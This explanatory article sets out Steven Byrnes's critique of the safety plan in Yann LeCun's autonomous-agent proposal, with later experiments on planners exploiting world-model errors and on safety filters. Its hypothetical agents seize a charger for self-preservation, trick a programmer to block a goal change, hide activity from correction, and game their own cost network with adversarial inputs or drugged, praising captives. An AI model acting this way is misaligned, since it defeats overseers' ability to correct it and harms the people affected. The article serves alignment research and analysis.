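# Steven Byrnes's critique of the alignment plan in Yann LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence"

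## How does LeCun's proposed agent work, and what is supposed to make it safe?

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* is a position paper that sketches a machine that would learn how the world works mostly by watching it, plan its actions, and act on drives that its builders fix from the start. LeCun, a New York University professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, was chief AI scientist at Meta when he posted version 0.9.2 on OpenReview on 27 June 2022. Steven Byrnes, who works full time on how to give brain-like AI safe motives, replied on 8 May 2023 with *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, published on the online forum LessWrong. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what people intend. Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how such a machine would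 work, but disputes the claim that it would be kind or controllable.

LeCun's paper is mostly about making machines more capable. Its case for safety depends on one component, the function that scores how bad a situation is for the agent. What that function can do depends on where it is in the agent's architecture.

### The six modules

LeCun divides the agent into six parts. *Perception* uses sensor readings to estimate the current state of the world. This estimate is a latent state, a list of numbers whose meaning is learned from data and not designed for people to read. The *world model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and fills in what the sensors miss. The *cost* module turns a state into a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's discomfort, with high values corresponding to pain and low values to pleasure. *Short-term memory*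 stores states with their costs. The *actor* proposes sequences of actions and improves them. The *configurator* sets up the other five parts for the task at hand.

The cost module has two parts. Designers write the intrinsic cost by hand, and training does not change it. The critic is a trained network that predicts the future intrinsic cost.

A household robot built on LeCun's design might have to carry a mug of hot tea from the kitchen to someone on the sofa while a child plays on the carpet in between. Its perception module estimates where the mug, the child and the furniture are. Its world model predicts what would happen if the robot rolled forward, and its cost module scores the predicted result.

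LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, meaning a computer can calculate how much a slight change in any input would raise or lower the cost. Planning relies on this.

### One planning episode

The agent can act in two ways, which LeCun compares to Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. The slow way, "Mode-2", has seven steps.

1. Perception encodes the sensor readings $x$ as a state $s[0] = \mathrm{Enc}(x)$: mug in the gripper, child on the carpet, battery half full.
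2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions $a[0], a[1], \dots$, say a straight line across the carpet.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one at a time, by $s[t+1] = \mathrm{Pred}(s[t], a[t])$. In one of them a wheel runs over the child's hand.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores, $F(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s[t])$, where $T$ is the number of steps the plan looks ahead and $C(s[t])$ is the cost of the state at step $t$.
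5. The actor changes the actions so that $F$ falls. With gradient descent it computes how $F$ responds to each action and moves a little way downhill, $a[t] \leftarrow a[t] - \eta\, \partial F / \partial a[t]$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The path bends away from the child. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the plan stops improving.
6. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, and then starts again with fresh sensor readings.
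7. Memory stores the states and their costs, for training the critic later.

Control engineers have long used this procedure, which they call model-predictive control. LeCun points out that here, unlike in the usual version, the agent learns the world model and, through the critic, part of the cost. When the choice is between passing left or right of a table, there may be no smooth gradient to follow, and the actor needs another search method, such as tree search.

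The child may move, so LeCun lets the world model predict several futures for the same plan. The actor can then minimise either the average cost or a mix of the average and the variance. Including the variance makes it avoid gambles. Either way, step 4 scores predicted states, and the real carpet is unaffected until the robot moves.

Planning like this takes a lot of computation, so the agent can also train a "policy module" to copy the actions that its plans produced, and then act directly from the perceived state. LeCun calls this "Mode-1" and notes that it uses neither the world model nor the cost to select the action. This matters more for safety than the paper suggests. The cost function has shaped the agent's habits only through earlier plans, so a robot that delivers tea out of habit doesn't check its drives before it moves.

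### The cost function and its drives

The cost of a state $s$ is the sum of the two halves, and each half is a weighted sum of simpler terms:

$$C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)$$

$$IC(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i\, IC_i(s), \qquad TC(s) = \sum_{j=1}^{l} v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

$IC$ is the intrinsic cost, and $TC$ is the trainable cost, also called the critic. Each of the $k$ fixed terms $IC_i$ stands for one drive. Each of the $l$ learned terms $TC_j$ predicts future discomfort or measures progress towards a subgoal, such as getting the tea to the sofa. The weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ determine how much each term counts at a given moment.

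LeCun steers the agent with an objective because behaviours programmed one by one fail when conditions change. An agent with an objective can find its own way round a chair that nobody expected. He also mentions shaping behaviour by training the agent on an expert's actions, or by inferring an objective from what experts do.

The critic learns from memory. For each moment $\tau$ the memory holds the state $s_\tau$ and its intrinsic cost. In the simplest version, training picks a state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time $\delta$ later, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared error

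$$\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau) \rVert^2.$$

If a tilted mug has often preceded a scald, the critic learns to assign tilted mugs a high cost, and the planner can avoid them without simulating the whole accident. The stored states may be ones the agent perceived or ones its world model predicted while planning, so the critic's training examples can include wrong predictions.

What goes into the intrinsic cost is the part on which Byrnes and LeCun disagree. LeCun offers suggestions in place of a specification:

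| Drive | Effect on the cost | What a sensor or program would measure, according to LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Pain and instinctive fear | High in harmful or dangerous conditions | Force overloads; dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity |
| Hunger | High when energy runs low | Energy reserves and power consumption |
| Curiosity | Low in new situations | Not specified |
| Agency | Low when the agent influences the world | Observable impact, not defined further |
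| Company and praise | Low when humans are near, interact or give praise | Not specified |
| Empathy | Low when nearby humans show joy, high when they are in pain | Not specified |

LeCun adds a few others, including a drive that makes a legged robot stand up and a high cost for wielding dangerous tools. Besides motivating the agent, curiosity leads it into varied situations, which gives the world model better training data. The entries in the right-hand column differ in how easily they can be measured, and this matters for safety. An engineer could already connect the hunger term to a battery gauge. No such gauge exists for joy, and the terms that lack a measurement are the ones meant to make the agent care about people.

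### Fixed terms, movable weights

LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside modification can change it. He says this is to prevent behavioural collapse or "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". If training could rewrite the tea robot's empathy term, the easiest way to lower the cost of a crying child might be to stop counting the crying.

But the configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and can change them from one task to the next, so the robot's choice can change even though the terms being weighted stay fixed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the direct route across the carpet scores 2 for power consumption, 1 for human pain and 3 for tea not yet delivered, while the detour scores 3, 0 and 4. With a weight of 10 on human pain and 1 on everything else, the direct route totals 15 and the detour 7, so the robot takes the detour. With a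 weight of 1 on human pain, the direct route totals 6 and the detour still totals 7, so the robot rolls over the child's hand. The two routes tie at a weight of 2.

The formula sets no lower bound on $u_i$. LeCun suggests that simple weights may suit the intrinsic cost, because more complex modulation could make the basic drives hard to control, and he reserves more flexible modulation for the critic. But the example requires only simple weights. How the configurator would arrive at those weights is unknown. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a task into subgoals. If the configurator does learn, then learning can change what the agent avoids, even if the cost terms themselves are immutable.

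### Guardrails

In later talks, LeCun gave the safety terms a more prominent place and called them a guardrail objective. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), presented at MIT in July 2023, splits the planner's aim in two. The task objective measures how far a predicted state is from the goal, and the guardrail objective consists of "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The planner looks for actions that minimise both. LeCun repeated the scheme at Harvard in March 2024, in a talk also titled *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024).

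The guardrail costs apply to the whole predicted sequence of states, so a plan that delivers the tea but scalds someone on the way scores badly. LeCun wants agents to plan in layers, each with its own guardrails. A high-level step such as "get to the airport" becomes a target for the layer below, and so on down to limb movements. In the MIT slides, LeCun extends the idea to chatbots, which would plan the content of an answer as a set of numbers, check it against guardrails such as factuality and toxicity, and then put it into words. He presents this as a replacement for fine-tuning on human ratings, the usual way of shaping a language model's behavior.

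LeCun used the word "guardrails" before the talks, in the 2022 paper, which warns that loose control over the intrinsic cost could affect "cost terms that implement safety guardrails". Byrnes set out to copy everything specific in the paper about the intrinsic cost but left that sentence out. The omission does his argument little harm, since the sentence describes no particular guardrail. The idea appeared even earlier in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview from February that included the violation of "hard-coded behavioral constraints" among the discomforts that the intrinsic cost registers.

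The slides describe guardrails as both costs and constraints. A cost can be outweighed by other costs, as human pain was on the carpet when its weight was 1, whereas a constraint rules out a plan regardless of what the plan would gain. LeCun seems to have grown more confident between the two lectures. At MIT he concluded that guardrail objectives can make such systems safe, and at Harvard that they can make them "safe by construction". Both claims require that the guardrail measure the right thing, the world model predict the harm, and the actor find a plan that avoids it. LeCun knows that the second condition is not yet assured, because both lectures list planning with inaccurate world models, and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain, as unsolved problems.

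### What LeCun and his colleagues have built since

The world model is the part of the design that has made the most progress. LeCun proposes building it as a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which encodes the present $x$ as a representation $s_x$ and the future $y$ as $s_y$, and learns to predict $s_y$ from $s_x$. Because a JEPA predicts representations rather than every pixel of the next video frame, it can leave out carpet fibres and other details that nobody could predict. Training minimises the error $D(s_y, \mathrm{Pred}(s_x, z))$, where $D$ measures distance and $z$ stands for whatever the present does not reveal, such as which way a child will crawl. Training must also keep the representations informative. Otherwise the encoders could produce the same output for every input, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless.

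The cost function takes these representations as its input. A JEPA tends to drop what is hard to predict, and that may include something a guardrail needs. As a partial remedy, LeCun proposes in the 2022 paper that designers train extra outputs to predict variables they already know to be relevant, which for the tea robot might include the distance to the nearest hand. This would help only with hazards that someone had thought of.

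By the time of the Harvard lecture, LeCun had results from I-JEPA, trained on still images, and V-JEPA, trained on video. They measured how well the learned representations worked for recognising objects and actions, and did not test an agent with drives. Hierarchical planning was still a project on "toy planning problems".

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after about twelve years as its chief AI scientist, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), and is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which develops world models and has raised $1.03 billion. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported from a conference in July that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build an alternative. That alternative is still at the research stage, and Tech Times reported that preprints released by LeCun's circle in late May 2026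 found current models brittle. In an interview with James Manyika of Google, *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun said he was devoting all his efforts to systems that find an abstract representation of a phenomenon and use it to make predictions. This work develops the world model but does not change the intrinsic cost proposed in the 2022 paper.

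## Why does Byrnes think this cost function would not make the AI kind or controllable?

Byrnes argues that the drives that serve the agent itself (hunger, pain and curiosity) would give a capable planner reasons to escape human control, and that nobody knows how to write the social drives that LeCun relies on to make the agent kind. No such agent exists yet, so his argument is about how LeCun's planner would behave if it worked as intended.

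### Hunger, pain and curiosity

Very different goals tend to call for the same means, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and preventing changes to the goals themselves. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. Byrnes quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead".

The hunger term in the tea robot's cost function reads a battery gauge. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a flat battery has a cost of 100 and that the robot's world model has learned that the family forgets to put it on the charger one time in ten. Waiting for the family then has an expected cost of 10. Dragging the charger behind the sofa, where only the robot can reach it, has a cost of 3 for the power used. The planner picks the lower-cost plan, so the robot takes control of the charger even though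 nobody gave it a drive for control.

Byrnes's own examples are an AI that sweet-talks people into recharging it, or gets itself into a position where it needs no permission. The same reasoning applies to pain, which people might cause or fail to prevent, and to curiosity, which they might fail to satisfy.

The effect depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his online introduction to brain-like AI, Byrnes (2022, revised 2026) traces it to preferences about the future, mainly about what happens weeks or months away, because gaining power takes time to bring benefits. A robot that planned only ten seconds ahead would leave the charger alone. But LeCun gives his agent the ultimate goal of minimising intrinsic cost "over the long run", and he includes the critic partly to predict outcomes further ahead than the planner can.

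Byrnes doubts that deleting the three drives would solve the problem. He argues that the agent may not work without curiosity, and that almost any goal worth giving to a capable agent has the same effect, even designing a better solar cell. In the chapter, he gives the example of an AI system built to cure cancer, whose programmer is about to give it a different goal. The system predicts that a cure will be less likely if it lets her, so it scores that plan worse than a plan to trick her into leaving the goal alone.

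Byrnes is less pessimistic about curiosity in the chapter than in the post. He argues that developers could probably switch off that drive once the agent was intelligent enough, and that this should eventually improve its abilities. LeCun's design already lets them adjust the weight on the curiosity term. But it is hard to know when to do so, and developers might have to find the right time by trial and error, on agents that could already be deceiving them.

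Treating the machine well is another proposed solution, but it would make the robot cooperate only while the predicted cost of cooperating stayed low. If the family forgets the charger only once in a hundred times, the predicted cost of waiting is 1, and the robot leaves the charger where it is. Once the family decides to replace the robot with a newer model, that cost rises to 100. People also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and many of them are good colleagues, but Byrnes points out that sociopaths have all three drives too and may act kindly only for as long as it serves them. He wants an AI for which kindness is an end in itself, and he thinks its builders would have to put that motive in explicitly.

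### A network that scores kindness

LeCun suggests giving the AI kind motives through cost terms for human company, praise, joy and pain. Byrnes expects trouble even if these work, because the agent would also have selfish drives and he sees no strong reason to expect the kind ones to outweigh them. His main objection, though, is that nobody knows what code to write for the kind motives. LeCun describes them in only a few sentence fragments, so Byrnes had to guess at an implementation, which has five steps, and he invited LeCun to correct him.

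1. A robot with a camera and microphone moves about, perhaps at random, and records video.
2. Paid online workers rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions about people near the robot.
3. Programmers combine the five ratings into one score. Four of them raise it, and human pain lowers it.
4. A neural network learns to predict this score for any frame.
5. Programmers freeze the network, so that it stops learning, and put it inside the intrinsic cost beside pain and curiosity.

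Byrnes calls the frozen network the Prosociality Score Model. A high score from it means a low cost for the agent. He specifies a weighted average but gives no weights. With equal weights a plain sum produces the same ranking:

$$S = r_{\text{interaction}} + r_{\text{joy}} + r_{\text{company}} + r_{\text{praise}} - r_{\text{pain}}$$

The table below applies this to an ordinary evening, with invented ratings, and to a scene that Byrnes describes. In his scene, the AI has strapped people into beds on morphine and heroin drips, and they are so delirious that they thank it again and again.

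| Question | Ordinary evening | Drugged captives |
|---|---|---|
| Am I interacting with humans? | 7 | 10 |
| Are nearby humans experiencing joy? | 6 | 10 |
| Am I in the company of humans? | 8 | 10 |
| Is a human praising me? | 3 | 10 |
| Is a human in pain? | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 23 | 40 |

Byrnes scores pain as zero, but his scale starts at 1. With a 1 instead, the captives score 39, which is still the highest total the five questions allow. An evening with a free and sober family could not score higher, because none of the questions is about consent.

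Byrnes offers the scene as an edge case. When a commenter said that some moral theories would count the captives as better off, he replied that the scene was "not a prediction", only one of a nearly infinite number of cases that the network would score badly. He added that anyone who liked the heroin drips would have no strong reason to expect them from LeCun's design either.

Byrnes also concedes that the agent wouldn't necessarily pursue a high score, just as a person can know that heroin feels good and not seek it out. LeCun's agent may have less protection than a person, though, because its intrinsic cost scores imagined states as well as perceived ones. The planner could therefore find the captives' high score by simulation, without ever having drugged anyone.

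### From familiar scenes to new ones

The table is based on the assumption that the network would rate the captives as a human worker using the same questions would. Byrnes doubts that too. A trained network is much less dependable on inputs unlike its training examples, which researchers call out-of-distribution. The workers rated frames of a robot flailing, but the frozen network would later have to score any situation a capable agent could bring about.

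Byrnes imagines an agent that finds films of happy people pleasing because the network responds to them as it does to real happy people. The agent starts making its own films. While adjusting the settings in its editing software, it discovers that certain textures get enormous scores from the network, and it watches the result on a loop. The textures are an adversarial input, one selected because a model misjudges it. An outside attacker usually selects such inputs, but here the agent selects one that a part of itself misjudges.

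LeCun's rule that nothing may modify the intrinsic cost doesn't prevent this, since the agent changes the network's input without modifying the network. A commenter on the post described a related trick, in which an agent makes sure it never finds out about the harm it causes. If the network scores only what the camera shows, the tea robot could lower its cost by leaving the room before the child starts to cry.

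Ordinary testing could easily miss such errors. Let $C(a)$ be the cost that plan $a$ ought to receive and $e(a)$ the agent's error in judging it. The planner chooses

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \,[\,C(a) + e(a)\,],$$

so a plan can win because it is good or because the agent badly underestimates its cost. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 plans deserve a cost of 10 and get it, while one deserves 50 and gets 2. A tester who draws plans at random will meet the bad one once in a thousand draws, on average. A planner that searches all of them picks it every time.

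LeCun's differentiable modules would speed up this search. People who try to fool an image classifier often compute how its output responds to each pixel and alter the picture accordingly. LeCun's planner adjusts its actions in much the same way, but it has less freedom because it can only aim for states that its world model predicts it can reach.

The critic has the same problem. It learns from costs already in memory, but an agent able to invent new technology will consider plans unlike anything it has stored. If the critic wrongly assigns a very low cost to one of these plans, the search will tend to find it, and the agent will treat it as a brilliant idea. In his chapter, Byrnes describes the critic as matching pieces of a new thought to old thoughts whose results it knows. This matching is least reliable for new ideas, which are partly what make an agent useful.

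Whether LeCun's agent could learn kindness from its upbringing depends partly on what its critic learns. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023), lecture notes based on talks LeCun gave in July 2022, describes the hard-wired cost as a model of basic needs such as pain, pleasure and hunger. It attributes the influence of culture, norms and other people to changes in the critic. But the critic predicts discomfort. If the agent's family scolds it for each lie they detect, its memory fits two lessons equally well: that lying leads to discomfort, and that getting caught does. Byrnes uses the same two lessons to show how several critics can agree about the past but disagree about a new plan.

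### Outer and inner alignment

In a footnote, Byrnes links the two generalisation problems to a distinction common in alignment research. *Outer alignment* means that the intrinsic cost is low when the agent does what its designers intended and high when it doesn't. The frozen network's errors are failures of outer alignment. *Inner alignment* means that a plan appeals to the agent to the extent that it really would lead to low intrinsic cost. The critic's errors are failures of inner alignment.

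The tea robot needs both a good intrinsic cost and an accurate critic. If it used the five-question score, a perfect critic would correctly predict that drugged captives bring very low cost. With a perfect intrinsic cost but a poor critic, the robot would pursue plans that turned out to have a high cost. Byrnes notes in the chapter that better prediction can even make things worse, since an accurate critic would also predict how much the agent could lower its cost by hacking its own cost module. He therefore doubts that researchers should solve the two problems separately. If they could read the critic's internal workings, they could compare the agent's motives directly with what the designers wanted, even if the intrinsic cost were imperfect.

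In the failure that worries Byrnes, every module works as designed, and the planner and critic together still produce a plan to kill people. When a commenter asked about other kinds of failure, Byrnes said he thought the more exotic ones, such as a world model with a hidden planner inside it, were quite unlikely in this kind of system.

Developers now deal with misdirected agents by switching them off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes's example is an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners that collected points by spinning in circles while on fire. Its programmers could start rewarding it for passing markers along the course instead. He expects this method to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat its programmers' corrections as an obstacle. The self-made film is odd but harmless until the agent realises that someone might stop it. The argument about hunger and pain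 then applies to the film too, and the agent has a reason to hide what it is doing. Penalising unfamiliar plans might help, but Byrnes expects the obvious ways of doing this to severely impair the agent's ability to learn and invent.

### Latent states that keep changing

One commenter correctly pointed out that the reconstruction misdescribes the intrinsic cost in LeCun's paper, which takes latent states as input, not video frames. This matters because a texture that causes errors in a network that takes pixels as input might have no effect once perception has converted the image into a summary of the scene. Byrnes accepted that this could make the frozen network's problem milder but saw no reason for it to disappear, and he maintained that both generalisation problems remained.

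He then argued that latent states would make the labelling harder, because a worker can look at a video frame but can't read the numbers in a latent state. Those numbers may also reflect how the agent is thinking about the scene. Suppose someone feels physically well but is in psychological distress. Byrnes would want a low cost when the agent is thinking about the person's physical well-being and a high cost when it is thinking about their distress, but a worker can't tell from the numbers which one the agent is thinking about. Programmers could instead have the worker rate each frame and apply that rating to the latent state it produced, but then both ways of thinking about the scene would get the same label.

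Byrnes also raised a problem he could not resolve. The intrinsic cost has to stay fixed, but the agent keeps learning, so the meaning of its latent states can change. Suppose the 412th number in the tea robot's list rises when a child cries. After another year of learning, that number might track dishwasher noise, and the frozen network would still score it as a child's distress. Retraining the network would break LeCun's rule that the intrinsic cost must not learn. Freezing perception would keep each number's meaning stable, but the robot could no longer improve how it represents what it sees.

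Animals face a version of this puzzle, which Byrnes calls the symbol grounding problem. Genes can build fixed circuits, but they can't specify in advance which brain cells will represent a particular acquaintance. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025), another chapter of the series, Byrnes sketches how geese might solve this problem. Between about 13 and 16 hours after a gosling hatches, a crude inborn detector reacts to anything roughly like a mother, and a learning circuit records what the gosling is seeing at the time. Then the circuit stops learning, and the gosling follows whatever matches the record. Byrnes calls this sketch plausible but says he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether it is correct. If it is, a fixed module can pick out learned concepts, though imprecisely, since goslings also imprint on boots and boxes. The circuit would still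 stop recognizing its target if the representations feeding it changed much after it stopped learning.

A commenter answered the puzzle by treating immutability as a matter of degree. The world model could learn slowly enough for the cost terms, the tools for reading it and the people in charge to keep up, perhaps changing little in any five-year period. Separate networks could translate latent states into text for people to check, although the commenter did not know how to train them alongside the critic. Slow learning would reduce the drift, but it would seriously conflict with LeCun's main aim of building a machine that learns about the world quickly.

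### Would pretraining help?

Another commenter asked why LeCun would rely on human ratings alone. The commenter suggested that a network could first learn to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text and video, which is called self-supervised learning, and then rate how a person would feel in any situation. Byrnes replied that a network trained only to predict the next frame can't answer questions about feelings. Chatbots can answer questions because they get further training after the prediction stage. Someone else suggested a workable version, in which programmers train a small classifier on the predictor's internal representations, using a modest number of rated videos. Byrnes said he had already assumed something like this. It is standard practice, and he thinks the hard problems are elsewhere.

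Pretraining would probably make the network better at recognising joy and pain in unfamiliar settings, but it would not change what the network is trained to judge. A network that judged feelings perfectly would still classify the drugged captives as feeling wonderful. Experiments would also be needed to find out what happens when a planner searches for the network's remaining errors, since better average accuracy does not settle this.

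### Two claims of different strength

Late in the discussion Byrnes separated two claims. The strong one is that LeCun's suggestions would "almost definitely" produce AIs that want to kill people. The weaker one is that nobody has an intrinsic cost good enough to give strong reason to believe otherwise.

The strong claim goes further than the post's argument and depends on a reconstruction that LeCun never endorsed and that gets the input wrong. The post concludes that the agent would *probably* end up with strange and unpredictable motives, and Byrnes only guesses that these would add to the pressure towards seizing control. He also agrees that the proposal is easy to improve. One commenter wanted the agent to predict how well-informed, unmanipulated people today would judge a plan's outcome. That would count against the captives scene, and Byrnes accepted it as an example of doing better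 than "perceiving joy in nearby humans".

These corrections don't affect the weaker claim, because it doesn't depend on what LeCun had in mind. A single convincing cost function would refute it, but Byrnes says he doesn't have one. He has proposals for which it seems "at least possible" that the AI would not want to kill anyone, which he considers a much weaker standard. He repeated the challenge in April 2025 in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, which criticised another plan for powerful AI, based on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). He was still working on the problem in July 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, with human social and moral drives as a possible starting point.

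## Do planners really exploit errors in learned models and costs?

Part of Byrnes's argument about search is arithmetic. Suppose an agent compares $N$ equally good plans, and its estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The plan that looks best is then the one whose error raises its estimate the most. On average, the agent overrates that plan by about $1.5\sigma$ when $N$ is 10, $3.2\sigma$ when $N$ is 1,000 and $4.9\sigma$ when $N$ is a million. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to planners with learned world models and approximates its size as $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$. The approximation is somewhat too high ($3.7\sigma$ for 1,000 plans) but shows how slowly the effect grows with $N$.

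If the plans are equally good, the agent loses nothing by picking the most overrated one. Problems arise when it can predict the costs of some kinds of plan more accurately than others. In an invented example, familiar plans have a true cost of 10 and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 1, while unfamiliar plans have a true cost of 17 and errors with a standard deviation of 5.

| Plans of each kind | Average estimate for the best-looking familiar plan | Average estimate for the best-looking unfamiliar plan |
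|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

The unfamiliar plans are all worse than the familiar ones. With ten plans of each kind, the top-scoring familiar plan scores better on average than the top-scoring unfamiliar one, but with a thousand of each, the top-scoring unfamiliar plan scores far better.

Real planners differ from this model in two ways. Similar plans get similar errors, so a thousand plans give fewer than a thousand independent chances of a mistake. But planners also move towards plans that score well, including plans whose high scores are errors, instead of drawing plans at random.

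### Gradient descent and adversarial inputs

The formulas show how closely LeCun's gradient planning resembles a standard attack on an image classifier. The attacker computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big),$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $L$ measures its error on the correct label $y$, and $\epsilon$ keeps the change to the image $x$ small. The planner's update, $a \leftarrow a - \eta\, \partial F/\partial a$, also follows a trained network's gradients, but it has no $\epsilon$ to keep the plan near familiar inputs.

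LeCun co-authored a paper describing an experiment in which gradient-based planning exploited a world model's errors (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025, *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*). The researchers used DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features a pretrained vision network would extract from future images. The planner's cost was the distance between the predicted final state and the state encoded from a picture of the goal. In a maze task, gradient descent steadily lowered the predicted distance, but the true distance did not fall with it when the researchers ran the plans in a simulator.

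They compared this with the cross-entropy method, which uses no gradients. It samples a few hundred action sequences, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones around them, and repeats. In the maze, it showed almost no gap between prediction and reality.

The researchers then tried two remedies. The first was to run the planner's plans in the simulator and add the true outcomes to the world model's training data, so that the model could learn from the planner's mistakes. The second was adversarial training. For each recorded step, they nudged the state and action in the direction that most increased the model's prediction error, and trained the model to still predict the recorded outcome. The table gives success rates in per cent over 50 trials, with replanning after each action.

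| Task | Gradient planning, original model | After training on the planner's mistakes | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Maze (PointMaze) | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Passing through a door (Wall) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |

Training on the planner's mistakes helped only in the maze. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone won't fix gradient planning, and they credit adversarial training with smoothing the cost surface that the planner descends. The result is encouraging for LeCun's design, but the adversarial perturbations were small, and larger ones could make planning worse. Byrnes worries about plans far from anything in the training data.

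More experience does help when the world has changed. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) altered the physics of a task after training and let the world model keep learning over 500 episodes. The updated model planned better than a frozen copy and came close to the study's offline reference.

### Longer searches and worse plans

Planners that don't use gradients can have the same problem. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran the cross-entropy method for 30 rounds and executed its current plan after every round, always from the same starting point. On 148 problems in the Wall task, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30. When they extended the search to 60 rounds, it fell to 28%. The predicted cost kept falling as the plans got worse.

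They then took the problems solved in at least one round and counted how many the final plan failed to solve. Across thirteen combinations of task, world model and planner, this failure rate was between 14% and 68% in seven and at most 8% in the other six. It was zero on the maze with DINO-WM, which fits the small gap that Agrawal and colleagues measured there.

On Wall, Tian and colleagues traced the losses to a mistake in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the video frames but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal, but the planner found plans that relied on the discrepancy and used actions that were too large. When the researchers corrected the labels and retrained the model, success rose to 82%. This is a small, real case of what Byrnes describes, in which a search finds an error that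 ordinary testing missed. The error was easy to fix once someone knew the cause.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), again including LeCun, warn of the same danger in *stable-worldmodel*. They write that a model can succeed on standard benchmarks and still misunderstand the underlying physics. Their platform lets researchers change a task's appearance, shapes and physical properties to expose such failures.

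A planner can also fail without exploiting an error, because it never tries a good plan. Jia and colleagues separated the two cases by scoring a known solution with the planner's own cost. They attributed the failure to the search if the solution scored better than everything the planner had tried, and to the predictions if a failing plan scored as well or better.

With DINO-WM on the block-pushing task, 29 of 34 failures came from the search. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 failures came from the predictions. Making the search four times larger raised successes on block pushing from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, it lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes went from 45 to 43. With a second world model, successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance. When the researchers stored the block-pushing model's numbers at progressively lower precision,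 most of its failures changed from search failures to prediction failures.

The two studies seem to disagree about Wall, where Jia and colleagues attribute 19 of 25 failures to the search. Both can be right, because a failing plan may look better to the planner than an earlier plan that worked, while a path it never tried would have looked better still. *IMWM* (2026) gives stronger evidence that search has its own limits. It replaced the learned predictor with the true physics, and the planner barely improved.

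### Penalties for unfamiliar plans

The simplest penalty is a limit on the size of each action. Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which used a learned world model to control real robot arms, limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were unlike the training data. Tian and colleagues found that keeping actions within the range of the training data raised success from 39% to 52% on the Wall task but lowered it on two other tasks. Even with such a limit, a plan can combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts.

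Checking whether the predicted outcome looks unfamiliar worked no better. Standard novelty scores separated failing plans from working ones with an accuracy score of at most 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The planner had already selected plans whose predicted outcomes looked like success, so the predictions for failing plans looked as realistic as those for working ones.

Penalising disagreement among five world models raised success on Wall to 61%. Checking the planned actions against the predicted states worked better, raising success to 76% without retraining the world model. In this check, a small network estimates the total movement that would connect the predicted states, and the plan is penalised if its actions add up to a different total. But on tasks where the planner already worked well, the check brought no significant gain, and on one it lowered success from 67% to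 52%.

Safety filters are more direct and are close to LeCun's idea of a guardrail that acts as a constraint. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train a classifier to recognise failures in a world model's latent states. For each state, they calculate how close the robot would come to failure even if it acted as safely as possible from there. If the next action would make that distance too small, the filter substitutes a safer one.

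Such a filter inherits the world model's errors. In one example, the training images never showed a simulated car entering a certain hazard. When given a path into the hazard, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so the filter detected no failure. The researchers therefore trained several predictors and treated strong disagreement among them as a failure too.

They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one, from 1,000 starting positions:

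| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and uncertain predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Same, with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The cruder measure does not separate gaps in the model from inherent randomness. It led to the fewest failures but also the fewest successes. Seo and colleagues say that even their best filter cannot guarantee zero failures, partly because a model's predictions can be wrong in familiar situations.

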